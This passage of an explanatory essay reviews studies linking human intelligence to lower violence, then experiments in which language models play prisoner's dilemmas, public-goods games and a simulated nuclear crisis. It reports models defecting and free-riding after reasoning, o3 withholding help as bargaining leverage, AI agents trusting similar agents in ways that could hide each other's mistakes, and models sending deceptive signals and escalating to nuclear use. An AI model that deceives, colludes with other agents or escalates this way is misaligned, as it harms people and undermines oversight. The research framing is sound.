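### Fights that never reach a court

Surveys that ask people about their own violence can include those who were never caught. *Association between intelligence quotient and violence perpetration in the English general population* (Jacob, Haro and Koyanagi, 2018) analysed a 2007 survey of 6,872 people aged 16 or over. Participants were asked whether they had been in a physical fight or deliberately hit anyone in the past five years, and their IQ was estimated from a reading test. Among people with an IQ of 70–79, 16.3% said they had, compared with 2.9% of those with an IQ of 120–129.

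Based on these percentages, the odds of violence were about 6.5 times as high in the lower group. After Jacob and colleagues adjusted for demographic and behavioural factors, childhood adversity and mental illness, they were 2.25 times as high. Violence then no longer fell steadily as IQ rose. People with an IQ of 110–119 had about the same odds of violence as the group above them, and the odds were roughly twice as high in every group below 110. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that being very clever, rather than clever, makes people less violent.

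In *Smarter People Are Less Violent*, the psychologist Stewart-Williams summarises the researchers' suggested explanations for the link between intelligence and less violence. Intelligent people tend to have more stable lives because they do better at school and work. They are also better at foreseeing the bad consequences of hitting someone, and tend to have more self-control and empathy. Violence could also lower IQ, since fights can injure the brain. But Stewart-Williams points out that childhood intelligence predicts later violence, which head injuries from adult fights can't explain.

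### Intelligence and hot aggression

If intelligence reduces violence mainly by helping people control their temper, it should reduce reactive aggression more than planned aggression. *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a recent review that suggests it does. Researchers at the University of Valencia combined 131 studies and found that intelligence was linked mainly with reactive violence. In the studies that measured correlations between intelligence and aggression, which had 33,118 participants in all, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to −0.20. Even at −0.20, intelligence accounts for only about 4% of the variation in aggression.

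Members of the same team had earlier studied men who were violent towards their partners. *A Meta-analysis of Cognitive Functioning in Intimate Partner Violence Perpetrators* (Romero-Martínez, Sarrate-Costa and Moya-Albiol, 2023) found that these men scored about half a standard deviation below non-violent men on working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. The violent men also had more trouble switching their attention from one thing to another. People may be more likely to throw a punch in an argument if they can't stop attending to an insult or keep in mind what will happen afterwards.

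Among people who are already violent, intelligence seems to explain much less. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* concludes that intelligence isn't necessarily relevant to understanding how aggressive or psychopathic these young men are. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies suggesting that, among people with psychopathic personalities, the more intelligent may even be more prone to violence. If this is right, the effect of intelligence depends on temperament. More self-control may make a quick-tempered person with ordinary sympathies gentler, but it may only help someone without sympathy get away with violence.

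A machine with no reactive aggression might be less violent than a hot-tempered person, but making it more intelligent wouldn't reduce its aggression in the way these studies suggest, because it has no temper to control. For such machines, the human evidence would give little support to the claim that more capability brings less aggression, even if the machines were less violent than humans.

### Cleverer groups in the prisoner's dilemma

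People can also be harsh or generous without being violent, and experiments can measure this more precisely. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave university students a test of abstract reasoning, split them into higher- and lower-scoring groups, and had each group play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. The students didn't know how they had been sorted. In each round, players got 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12.

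Each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another with the same partner. The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates in the early games, but by the end the higher-scoring groups cooperated in 80–90% of choices and the lower-scoring groups in about 40%.

Much of the difference came from lapses. Once both players were cooperating, either could gain 2 points by defecting, but could then lose 23 points in every later round if the partner retaliated. Players with lower intelligence scores took the 2 points more often. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. In one test of goal neglect, people read out letters from one side of a screen until they see a sign to change sides. People with lower intelligence scores are more likely to ignore the sign.

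Small differences in the rate of lapses can have large effects. If each player in a cooperating pair defects by mistake in one round in 50, the pair has an 85% chance of getting through four rounds without a lapse. If each player lapses in one round in ten, the chance is 43%. Players may then start the next game by defecting if several partners have defected against them.

Results from two other games support this explanation. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, and neither can gain by breaking off to chase a hare. Higher- and lower-scoring groups cooperated equally well, because there was no short-term gain to resist. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which. Higher-scoring groups took turns more often, but once players in either group began taking turns, they rarely stopped.

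The cleverer students don't seem to have been kinder. Higher-scoring and lower-scoring students were about equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right or made them feel good. When a partner defected, the higher scorers retaliated at least as often as the lower scorers. A separate comparison grouped students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more at first, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the end.

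When the researchers lowered the chance of another round from 75% to 50%, most of the higher-scoring groups no longer reached high rates of cooperation, which is the clearest sign that the cooperation depended on incentives. By the last few games, an estimated 60% of their members were using a strategy of always defecting, compared with 4% when the chance was 75%.

Cooperation can still be stable when the chance of another round is 50%, but trying it is riskier. Suppose some partners will cooperate until you defect, and the rest always defect. With a 75% chance of another round, cooperating earns you 67 points more than defecting if your partner is willing to cooperate, and 13 points less if your partner always defects. Cooperating is then worth trying if at least 16% of partners are willing. With a 50% chance, the gain is only 21 points but the possible loss is still 13, so at least 38%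 must be willing. The cleverer students responded to this change much as someone carefully weighing the risk against the gain would.

Some evidence suggests that smarter people don't cooperate only out of self-interest. Proto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people sent money to a partner, who could send some back, and the game ended there. People with higher IQs sent more, although a purely selfish player would send nothing. When they were the receivers, they returned more than other people did to generous partners and less to stingy ones. This looks like a stronger sense of fairness.

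### When players know who is cleverer

In the experiments with sorted groups, players didn't know one another's scores. Three members of the same team later worked with the economist Marco Lambrecht to test whether knowing them changes how people play. For *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) gave 430 people a reasoning test and had them play one of three repeated games. In half of the conditions, a chart showed players their own score and roughly where their partner's lay.

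In the prisoner's dilemma, players who could see that they had the higher score were about 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the first round. The effect grew with the gap in scores. Their partners lost about 2 points on average in that round, and the higher-scoring players did not gain significantly from cooperating less.

The battle of the sexes game tested whether cleverer players would also try to get their own way. In the game, two friends want to eat together, but one prefers curry and the other pizza. If they choose the same restaurant, the one who prefers it gets 48 points and the other gets 25, and if they choose different ones, both get nothing. Players who knew they had the higher intelligence score insisted on their own favourite more often. They didn't get it more often, because the pairs ended up at different restaurants more often. Their partners got their own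 favourite less often than when the scores were hidden.

The researchers then made the outcome more unequal by cutting the lower payoff from 25 to 12. Higher-scoring players stopped pressing for the outcome they preferred, and lower-scoring players got their preferred outcome more often than when the scores were hidden. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that the higher-scoring players expected more resistance from people who had more to lose by giving in.

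These results suggest that cooperation can suffer when both sides know that one is more able, even if the stronger side gains nothing. A very capable AI system dealing with a person would probably know that it was the better reasoner. But the gap between two students is small, and the distrust may reflect human pride or a reasonable worry that a weaker player will make mistakes. A machine that could predict a person's mistakes might have less reason for distrust, although it could also better predict when the person was likely to back down.

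### Has reason made history less violent?

Pinker makes a similar argument about whole societies in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. He argues that many kinds of violence have declined over the centuries, partly because of an "escalator of reason". In his account, as people learn to think in general terms, they find it harder to claim that their own suffering matters more than a stranger's just because it is theirs. They also start to treat violence as a problem to solve instead of a contest to win.

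His evidence includes the long fall in murder rates, the end of practices such as human sacrifice, and a large rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century, especially on abstract puzzles. He also cites studies of individuals that link intelligence with less violent crime and more cooperation.

The rise in test scores that Pinker cites only partly matches the timing of changes in violence. Most of the fall in England's murder rate came before the twentieth century, and so before scores rose. The murder rate in the United States roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 1980, while scores were still rising. Reasoning could still have helped to produce courts, police forces and laws, which then reduced violence among people who reasoned no better than their ancestors. That would suggest that how violent an AI is depends more on the institutions around it than on its intelligence.

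The decline of war is more controversial than the decline of murder. The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied deaths in armed conflicts over about two thousand years, and argued in 2016 that the record doesn't show a decline. A few enormous wars account for a large share of the deaths, so the average over any quiet period is a poor measure of the underlying danger. If wars on the scale of the Second World War happened at random, once a century on average, about 45% of the gaps between them would last at least 80 years, even though the world was not becoming any safer.

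The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He studied how often states used force against one another when they had the opportunity, and how deadly their wars became. States used force less often after the Cold War, but he found no steady decline over the previous two centuries and no sign that wars had become less likely to grow very large. The two criticisms remove much of the support for the idea that better reasoning has already made great wars less likely, but they do not show that war has become more common, and they do not affect the evidence on murder.

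In Conversations with Tyler's *Steven Pinker on Language, Reason, and the Future of Violence*, Pinker tells the economist Tyler Cowen that he doesn't predict the future simply by extending past trends. Cowen argues that economic growth keeps making destruction cheaper, and asks how soon someone would blow up much of a city if anyone with $10,000 could do it. Pinker concedes that someone might do it before long. But he doubts that such weapons will ever be so cheap, and thinks the main limit on terrorism is how few people want to cause destruction for its own sake. He adds that advanced civilisations might give up war because it is a stupid way to get things that people could get by other means.

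Both treat the desire to destroy and the power to do it as separate, and intelligence can affect each differently. Suppose more intelligence halves the chance that someone commits an attack but multiplies the number of victims per attack by ten. There would be half as many attacks but five times as many victims. A falling rate of violence per person, or per machine, therefore does not by itself show that the world is becoming safer.

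### Carrying the human evidence over to machines

The human studies cover a narrow range of intelligence. Ten standard deviations above average is 20 points above average on the Swedish scale, which stops at 9. If the trend among full brothers continued that far, the man's 6.7% risk of a violent conviction would fall to about one in 4,000. Nobody has tested a mind like that, and even within the normal range, the English survey found little difference between the two highest groups.

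Everyone in these studies had human motives. Most people love somebody, feel some pity and want others to think well of them, and more foresight helps them act on those motives when they are angry. We can't infer from the studies what more intelligence would do for an agent with a different temperament. The studies also compare different people, and even two brothers differ in many ways besides their scores, whereas the claimed trend is about upgrading a machine.

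Fear of punishment may explain part of the link between intelligence and less violence in people. A man who can foresee a prison sentence, and who has a good job to lose, has strong reasons not to hit his boss. A machine might have no such reasons if it expected to escape detection or didn't care about being switched off. Good behaviour can depend heavily on what people expect to happen next, as it did for the students who mostly stopped cooperating when future rounds became less likely. A machine that expected to lose something it valued by behaving badly might behave well for the same reason.

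The measures of violence leave out much of the violence that clever people commit. Courts convict people for pub fights and robberies, but rarely for planning an air raid or running a torture programme that their own government has approved. If Sweden had gone to war, a conscript who scored 9 and directed artillery fire onto a town would have counted as less violent than one who scored 3 and broke another man's nose. One reader of Stewart-Williams's post commented that violence sometimes benefits the person who uses it, and that an intelligent person may correctly work this out. The studies are therefore much better evidence about illegal and impulsive violence than about the instrumental aggression that worries people about AI.

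Commentators on AI risk disagree about whether the lower rate of violence among more intelligent people counts against the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals are independent. Some think it does, and say that people who worry about AI have paid too little attention to research on crime and intelligence. They ask why cleverer people commit less violence if the thesis is true. Their opponents reply that large rockets blow up less often than small ones, but nobody would trust a rocket a hundred times larger than any yet built for that reason alone. However, we know that large rockets are safer because their owners spend more on testing them, and nobody has given a similar explanation for clever people.

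According to the studies, intelligent people tend to be less violent largely because they have more self-control, better jobs, more to lose and a clearer idea of what will happen if they attack someone. These can change what people do without changing what they ultimately want. General intelligence is also mostly unrelated to personality traits such as compassion, which is hard to explain if greater intelligence by itself gives people better goals. But the link between intelligence and empathy that Stewart-Williams mentions is evidence that it does, so the question isn't settled.

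Even a strong link between intelligence and good goals in humans wouldn't refute the thesis, but it might be evidence about which minds are likely. One reason to take it seriously is that clever people may be better at seeing through blind faith and tribal loyalty, so that their values converge as they think. But if they converge on desires that humans already share, a machine without those desires would have no reason to reach the same values. Language models may be a partial exception, since they could have learned some of the human link between intelligence and restraint from their training text.

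## Experiments with language models in games of cooperation

### Larger networks in two simple games

Researchers can enlarge a machine learner without changing anything else about it, which they can't do with a person. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues tried this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), using small neural networks that learned two video games by trial and reward.

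In Gathering, two players collect apples worth a point each. Either can also fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while after two hits. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to attack is to have the apples to oneself. The networks learned to attack more when apples were scarce and when hits kept the rival away for longer. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. Either can catch it alone, but both earn more if they are close together when one catches it.

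Larger networks attacked more in Gathering and hunted together more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by which behaviour was harder to learn. In Gathering, picking apples is easy but hitting a moving rival takes skill, so a small network never gets very good at attacking. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy but meeting up with a partner is hard. The larger networks used their extra capacity to learn the harder profitable behaviour in each game. Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so the payoffs alone would not have predicted the difference.

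Networks that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily in both games, probably because removing a rival takes time now and yields apples later. This effect was less expected, because in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a longer future favours cooperation, since the other player can retaliate. These networks treated each other as part of the environment and did not reason about how a rival would respond.

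### Twenty-five models and thirty-eight games

A language model starts a game with dispositions acquired from human writing and post-training. In the broadest survey of these dispositions, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games over 51,906 trials. Each model received the rules, the number of rounds and the full history of play, then chose between two options with meaningless labels such as J and F. The labels changed from trial to trial so that a preference for one letter could not be mistaken for cooperation.

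The models were about equally good at games that reward skill. They scored between 0.62 and 0.85 in coordination games, where both players want to make matching choices, and also scored similarly in auctions and in guessing games where players have to work out what others will think that others will think. They differed much more in how often they cooperated. Across ten games that set private gain against the common good, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, near the middle of that range. The comparison is rough because most of the models' games lasted ten rounds, which gave them more reason to cooperate early on.

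Models with similar strategic skill cooperated at different rates, so skill alone did not determine how cooperative they were. The orthogonality thesis would lead one to expect this, at least over this range of skill. But their skill scores were so close together that the survey can't show what a large jump in capability would do.

Among the 16 models that Affonso matched against one another, the more cooperative ones did not demand a smaller share when bargaining over a prize, so they were not more yielding in general.

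### Newer models and bigger models

Anthropic's larger models look much more cooperative than its small ones. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time, while the four Sonnet and Opus models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence in the survey that greater capability makes models gentler.

Part of the gap, however, comes from the models having different partners. Haiku was one of 16 mostly cheaper models that played one another as well as fixed programs such as tit for tat. The nine larger models, including Opus 4.6, played only the fixed programs. Haiku's partners had cooperated in the previous round 50% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus's partners, and both models nearly always answer a defection with a defection. If Opus had faced Haiku's mix of moves and answered each kind at its usual rate, it would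 have cooperated about 49% of the time after the first round, compared with 37% for Haiku. The gap would have shrunk from 32 percentage points to 12. This probably overcorrects, since some programs cooperated with Opus only because Opus had cooperated with them.

Newer versions of OpenAI's small models, by contrast, cooperated less. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 39% and GPT-5 Mini 6%, while the even smaller Nano models fell from 15% to 1.5%. These models all faced the same range of opponents, so differences in opponents can't easily explain the decline. The larger OpenAI models show no clear trend, with GPT-4.1 cooperating 54% of the time, GPT-5.3 23% and GPT-5.4 48%. Affonso treats the last figure as a partial recovery, though it comes from the easier set of opponents.

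Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 29% to 57% over three generations, again against the same range of opponents. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 36%, well below Gemini 3 Pro at 56%.

Newer models are generally more capable, so gains in capability went with less cooperation at one company and more at another. Affonso found that the developer predicted cooperation better than size, generation or reasoning ability did. He suspects the reason is differences in post-training. That would fit the results, but the survey can't isolate their effect. Three of the seven developers had only one model in the survey, and companies usually change a model's size, training text and post-training all at once when they release a new one. The larger models also played each game only once against each program, so their individual figures could easily be off by eight or ten points.

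### Cooperation as a value or as a tactic

A player who cooperates only to keep the other cooperating should stop in the last round, if it knows which round that is. People mostly do stop, and typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in that round. The models differed far more, as these percentages from Affonso show:

| | All rounds | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperates | After partner defects |
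|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 72 | 56 | 57 | 93 | 5 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 69 | 61 | 32 | 89 | 9 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56 | 54 | 0 | 78 | 3 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 54 | 47 | 2 | 72 | 2 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated at similar overall rates but almost always defected in round 10, the last round, so their cooperation looks tactical. Gemini's written reasoning also changed, from words like "trust" and "reputation" to words like "strategic" and "defect". Opus 4.6 did not change its behavior in the last round. Affonso suggests that it cooperates for its own sake, but grants that it may just not reason backwards from the last round.

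A habit of replying in kind could produce the same figure. If two copies of Opus 4.6 opened by cooperating and then responded to each other's last move at the rates in the table, regardless of the round number, they would be cooperating about 59% of the time by round 10. That is close to what the real model did against the fixed programs. If the two copies kept playing, cooperation would fall below 40%, because with a forgiveness rate of only 5%, each stray defection starts a run of retaliation.

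The interpretation of Gemini's play as tactical is also doubtful. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 in October. Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round if its partner had a good reputation. If the partner had a bad reputation, Gemini 3 cooperated more when the partner displayed friendly emotions. Two studies of the same model family thus found opposite last-round behavior because the model was given different information about the other player.

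Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that watching a model give something up can't reveal why it did so. The model might care about the other player, expect a favour in return, or think that they both want the same things. Perrault and Wilder propose changing one motive at a time. If a model becomes less generous once it learns that the other player will never find out, at least some of its generosity was meant to get something back. If it treats two partners differently although both are equally useful to it, it probably cares about one more than the other.

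Perrault and Wilder tested this in a simulated economy where each copy of a model pays 10 credits per round for its computing power and shuts down permanently if its balance drops below zero. In one version, a model with 9 credits chooses work for itself and for another model that has 20, and the other model never sees the choice. They found that different models cooperated for substantively different reasons. They also warn that changing how the task is described, or the role it suggests, can dramatically change what present models do. For many models, then, whether cooperation is a value or a tactic may depend on the wording of the prompt.

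### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This makes them better at mathematics and planning, so it is a fairly direct way to test whether more capability changes how a model treats others.

The first test in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) is a public goods game. Four players have 100 points each and can keep them or put them into a common pot, which is doubled and split evenly among all four. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so whatever the others do, a player ends up with 50 more points by keeping theirs. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

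OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut contributions by a similar amount. This is the cleanest evidence in the study because it compares the same model with and without added reasoning.

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same four companies, in 100 trials per game. The percentages that cooperated were:

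| | Prisoner's dilemma, ordinary | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, ordinary | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| **Google** (Gemini 2.0 Flash, with and without thinking) | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| **DeepSeek** (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| **Anthropic** (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without thinking) | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in all the models tested, but only barely in Claude, so thinking longer does not necessarily make a model selfish. DeepSeek's ordinary model was selfish in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning.

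The games in the table lasted a single round, so a player who wants only points does best by defecting. Nobody had told the models to want only points, but in one trial GPT-4o's list of steps ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest". Reasoning may have led the models to treat the question as a game theory exercise with a textbook answer. The more intelligent students in Proto and colleagues' experiment also mostly stopped cooperating when another round became less likely.

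On that reading, reasoning models should do better when the game repeats. But they did worse than GPT-4o in a ten-round version, where groups of four o1s earned 740 points on average and groups of four GPT-4os earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on their contributions, and GPT-4o then contributed less and less. However, o1 had little reason to plan for later rounds, because Li and Shirado deliberately didn't tell the models that the game would continue. They withheld this because the models might have read that cooperation is the best policy in a repeated game.

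In a second study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. It also chose between a group with no sanctions and one whose members could spend a token to reward another member with one token or punish them by taking away three. People in an earlier experiment with this design contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Meta's Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models, contributed 18.7 and 13.7. Two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, contributed only 5.4 and 9.2.

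Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested the third reasoning model, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. More reasoning led it to contribute more, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. It also made punishments more common relative to rewards, rising from about a fifth as frequent to nearly nine-tenths. Earnings fell, and at high effort they were about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each player would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

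Reasoning had almost no effect on cooperation in Affonso's repeated games. Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40% of the time without reasoning and 39% with it, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 29% of the time without it and 27% with it, and DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its ordinary one. The models knew from the start how many rounds they would play, which may explain why cooperation didn't collapse as it had in the single-round games.

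Later work suggests that reasoning makes models respond more to how their partners behave. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, the three reasoning models cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones, and the partner's strategy influenced them more than it did ordinary models. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see, which also affected cooperation in some models. Without explicit reasoning, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw eighty. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 cooperated almost every time, regardless of how many rounds they saw. When cooperation collapsed without reasoning, it did so erratically from run to run, whereas models that reasoned retaliated more systematically.

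The least flattering result for reasoning models comes from *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), in which agents shared an objective and lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 still withheld help on purpose, and terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" appeared 373 times in its reasoning. Both o3 and GPT-5-mini began to use the language of trading, although the task involved no market. GPT-4.1-mini also did poorly, but it almost never decided to withhold anything and was just bad at the task. A low score for teamwork can come from hard bargaining or from incompetence, and greater capability would fix only the incompetence.

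### When successful strategies multiply

A model can write a complete strategy in advance instead of choosing each move during play. The strategy then competes against others and spreads if it does well, as in the hawk–dove game. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked each of four models to write 25 cooperative, 25 aggressive and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strategies became computer programs and played matches of 1,000 rounds.

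The evolutionary part started with four cooperative, four aggressive and four neutral agents. Agents that earned more were more likely to be copied, with each copy replacing another agent, until all twelve were the same kind. By chance alone, aggressive agents would take over in a third of runs. With the plainest prompt, they took over in 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and in 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

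The payoffs explain this result. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies earned 3 points a round when they played each other. Its aggressive strategies earned about 1 point a round against each other and about 1.1 against the cooperative strategies, which stopped cooperating almost immediately.

This depends on reliable signals. When Zúñiga Bolívar made 10% of moves go wrong, aggressive takeovers became more common for every model and prompt style. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and moves also went wrong, aggressive agents won between 52% and 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected from their head start alone.

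The tournament measures how well each attitude performs when a given model writes the strategies. The results don't show the models' own preferences, because the instructions specified which attitude to write for. In one condition, the models criticised and rewrote their strategies. Claude's aggressive strategies earned 61% as much as its cooperative ones before the rewrite and 91% as much afterwards. Aggressive takeovers rose from 2% to 23%. A model that is better at improving plans is also better at improving an aggressive plan, if somebody asks for one.

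Payne and Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments with GPT, Gemini and Claude models in 2025, varying the chance that a match would end and collecting 32,000 written explanations of the moves. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, they found Gemini aggressive and OpenAI's models cooperative. His own tournament found a similar pattern, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the most aggressive and GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative. But Google's two models differed from each other more than some models from rival companies did, so one company's models don't necessarily behave alike. Each model's strategies also went through a coding model from the same developer, so some of the differences may reflect programming skill. Affonso let the models choose their own moves and found GPT-5 Mini among the least cooperative of all. A model's reputation for aggression or cooperation evidently doesn't carry over from one test to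 another, or from one version of the model to the next.

Larger populations may behave differently. Zúñiga Bolívar followed an earlier method of Willis and colleagues. He notes that they later simulated hundreds of agents that imitate one another and found that newer models made the agents' societies worse off.

### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten doesn't change which move is best. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to test whether a cooperation rate is a property of the model. Five models played 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, in five languages, with penalties ranging from 0.01 to 1,000 times the usual size.

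All five models changed their behaviour with the scale of the penalties. Grok 4.20 cooperated between 27% and 91% of the time, and mostly defected when the penalties were tiny. GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated between 44% and 68% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest, at 37–45%, close to its 40% in Affonso's games. Cooperation often rose in some models while it fell in others, so the average over all five shifted by only 15 points and was not representative of any of them. People also respond to larger stakes, but the effects are usually modest.

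Each model was also about twice as sensitive to the scale in its most sensitive language as in its least, and four of the five models were most sensitive in English. The Arabic and Chinese prompts contained a mistake, describing the outcomes as penalties but telling the model to maximise its reward, so these differences are weak evidence about culture.

Every prompt included a line telling the model that it was either cooperative or selfish. Strangely, when no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if they were told they were selfish. Qwen3 and Grok did so at every scale of penalties. Han and colleagues don't know why. One possibility is that the prompt described a police interrogation, in which a "cooperative" suspect is one who talks. If so, the models were following the instruction sensibly, but the researchers counted talking as a failure to cooperate.

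A model may also recognise the prisoner's dilemma from textbooks in its training data and give the answer it associates with them. Neutral labels such as J and F don't hide the game when the payoffs are the familiar 3, 0, 5 and 1. Zúñiga Bolívar's tournament partly tested this by having the models write their strategies for a real-world scenario, such as a trade negotiation, without the vocabulary of game theory. Aggressive takeovers rose for all four models, from 2% to 5% for Claude, from 2% to 12% for GPT-5.4 Mini, from 14% to 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 2% to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models may therefore behave well in the standard game partly because they recognise it.

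### From selfishness to aggression

A model that keeps its 100 points is being selfish, but it isn't trying to hurt anyone. The moves closest to aggression in these experiments are the beam in Gathering, o3's use of help as leverage, and the punishments, where a player accepts a loss to make another player worse off.

OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less often than their ordinary models in one of Li and Shirado's games, in which a model watches one player take points from another and can pay to fine the thief. GPT-4o fined the thief in 98% of trials, and o1, a reasoning model, did so in 59%. DeepSeek's reasoning model fined thieves slightly more often than its ordinary one. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models were also less generous, and Li and Shirado describe this combination as withdrawing from others instead of attacking them. Every model that Guzman Piedrahita and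 colleagues tested punished less often than it rewarded, while the people in the earlier experiment punished more than they rewarded. By that measure, even the models that contributed least were gentler than humans.

That kind of gentleness is worse for the victims. Fines are one way human groups deter free-riders, and a bystander who never pays to stop a thief leaves the thief better off. It is also unclear what a fine means to a model that can't spend the tokens it loses. Using real money might not help, since nobody knows whether a model would want it.

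Cooperation between machines can be bad for people. Perrault and Wilder mention recent security incidents in which OpenAI models showed a strong tendency to cooperate with similar agents. Two AI systems that always trust each other would get perfect scores in the prisoner's dilemma, but they could use the same trust to hide each other's mistakes. Most of these games have no outsider whom the players' cooperation could harm. They also lack moves that destroy the other player, which simulated nuclear crises include.

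## Simulated wars and simulated towns run by AI

### Thirty moves in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two rival nuclear states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each player had the power to destroy the other. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

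In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and how far it could trust its opponent. It then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal of its intentions, which could be a lie, and its actual move. Both sides decided at the same time.

The models picked their moves from a list of thirty, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. They saw only a description of each move. Payne also gave each move a number, hidden from the models, to measure how far they escalated:

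| Value | Moves |
|---|---|
| **−95 to −5** | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| **0** | Returning all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| **3 to 100** | Eleven moves from formal protest to all-out conventional war |
| **125 to 350** | Four nuclear signals, from a public hint to a direct threat against enemy forces |
| **450 to 725** | Three levels of limited nuclear attack |
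| **850 and 950** | Two threats of all-out nuclear attack |
| **1000** | A nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

After each turn, the side with the higher-numbered move gained territory, and a bigger gap between the two numbers meant a bigger gain. A side that got far enough ahead won immediately.

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

All three models used nuclear weapons in most of their games. These are the percentages of games in which each model reached a given level, counting both sides when it played itself:

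| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tactical use (450 or higher)** | 86 | 79 | 64 |
| **Strategic threat (850 or higher)** | 64 | 29 | 36 |
| **All-out nuclear war (1000)** | 0 | 7 | 14 |

The top row may overstate actual nuclear use, because everything from 450 up counts as use, including the threats at 850 and 950. A model that went straight from conventional fighting to threatening a city would count as having used a nuclear weapon even if it never fired one.

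Articles about the tournament use the figure 95% for different things. In Payne's paper, it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and also the share in which at least one side reached 450 (20 of 21 games in each case). The rate at which any one model reached 450 is lower, because a game counts even if only one of its two players did so. The nuclear policy analysts Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, also give 95% as the share of games in which at least one side made nuclear signals, but that happened in every game.

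Claude won eight of its twelve games against the other models, more than either of them. At low levels of conflict it did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust. At higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. This is instrumental aggression, which doesn't require anger. Payne suspects that a lack of emotion may even be part of the problem. Human leaders may have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945 partly because the idea horrifies people, and a machine that never panics may not feel that horror. Payne also suggests that humans may just have been lucky, since they have had only about eighty years to break the taboo on using these weapons.

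### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

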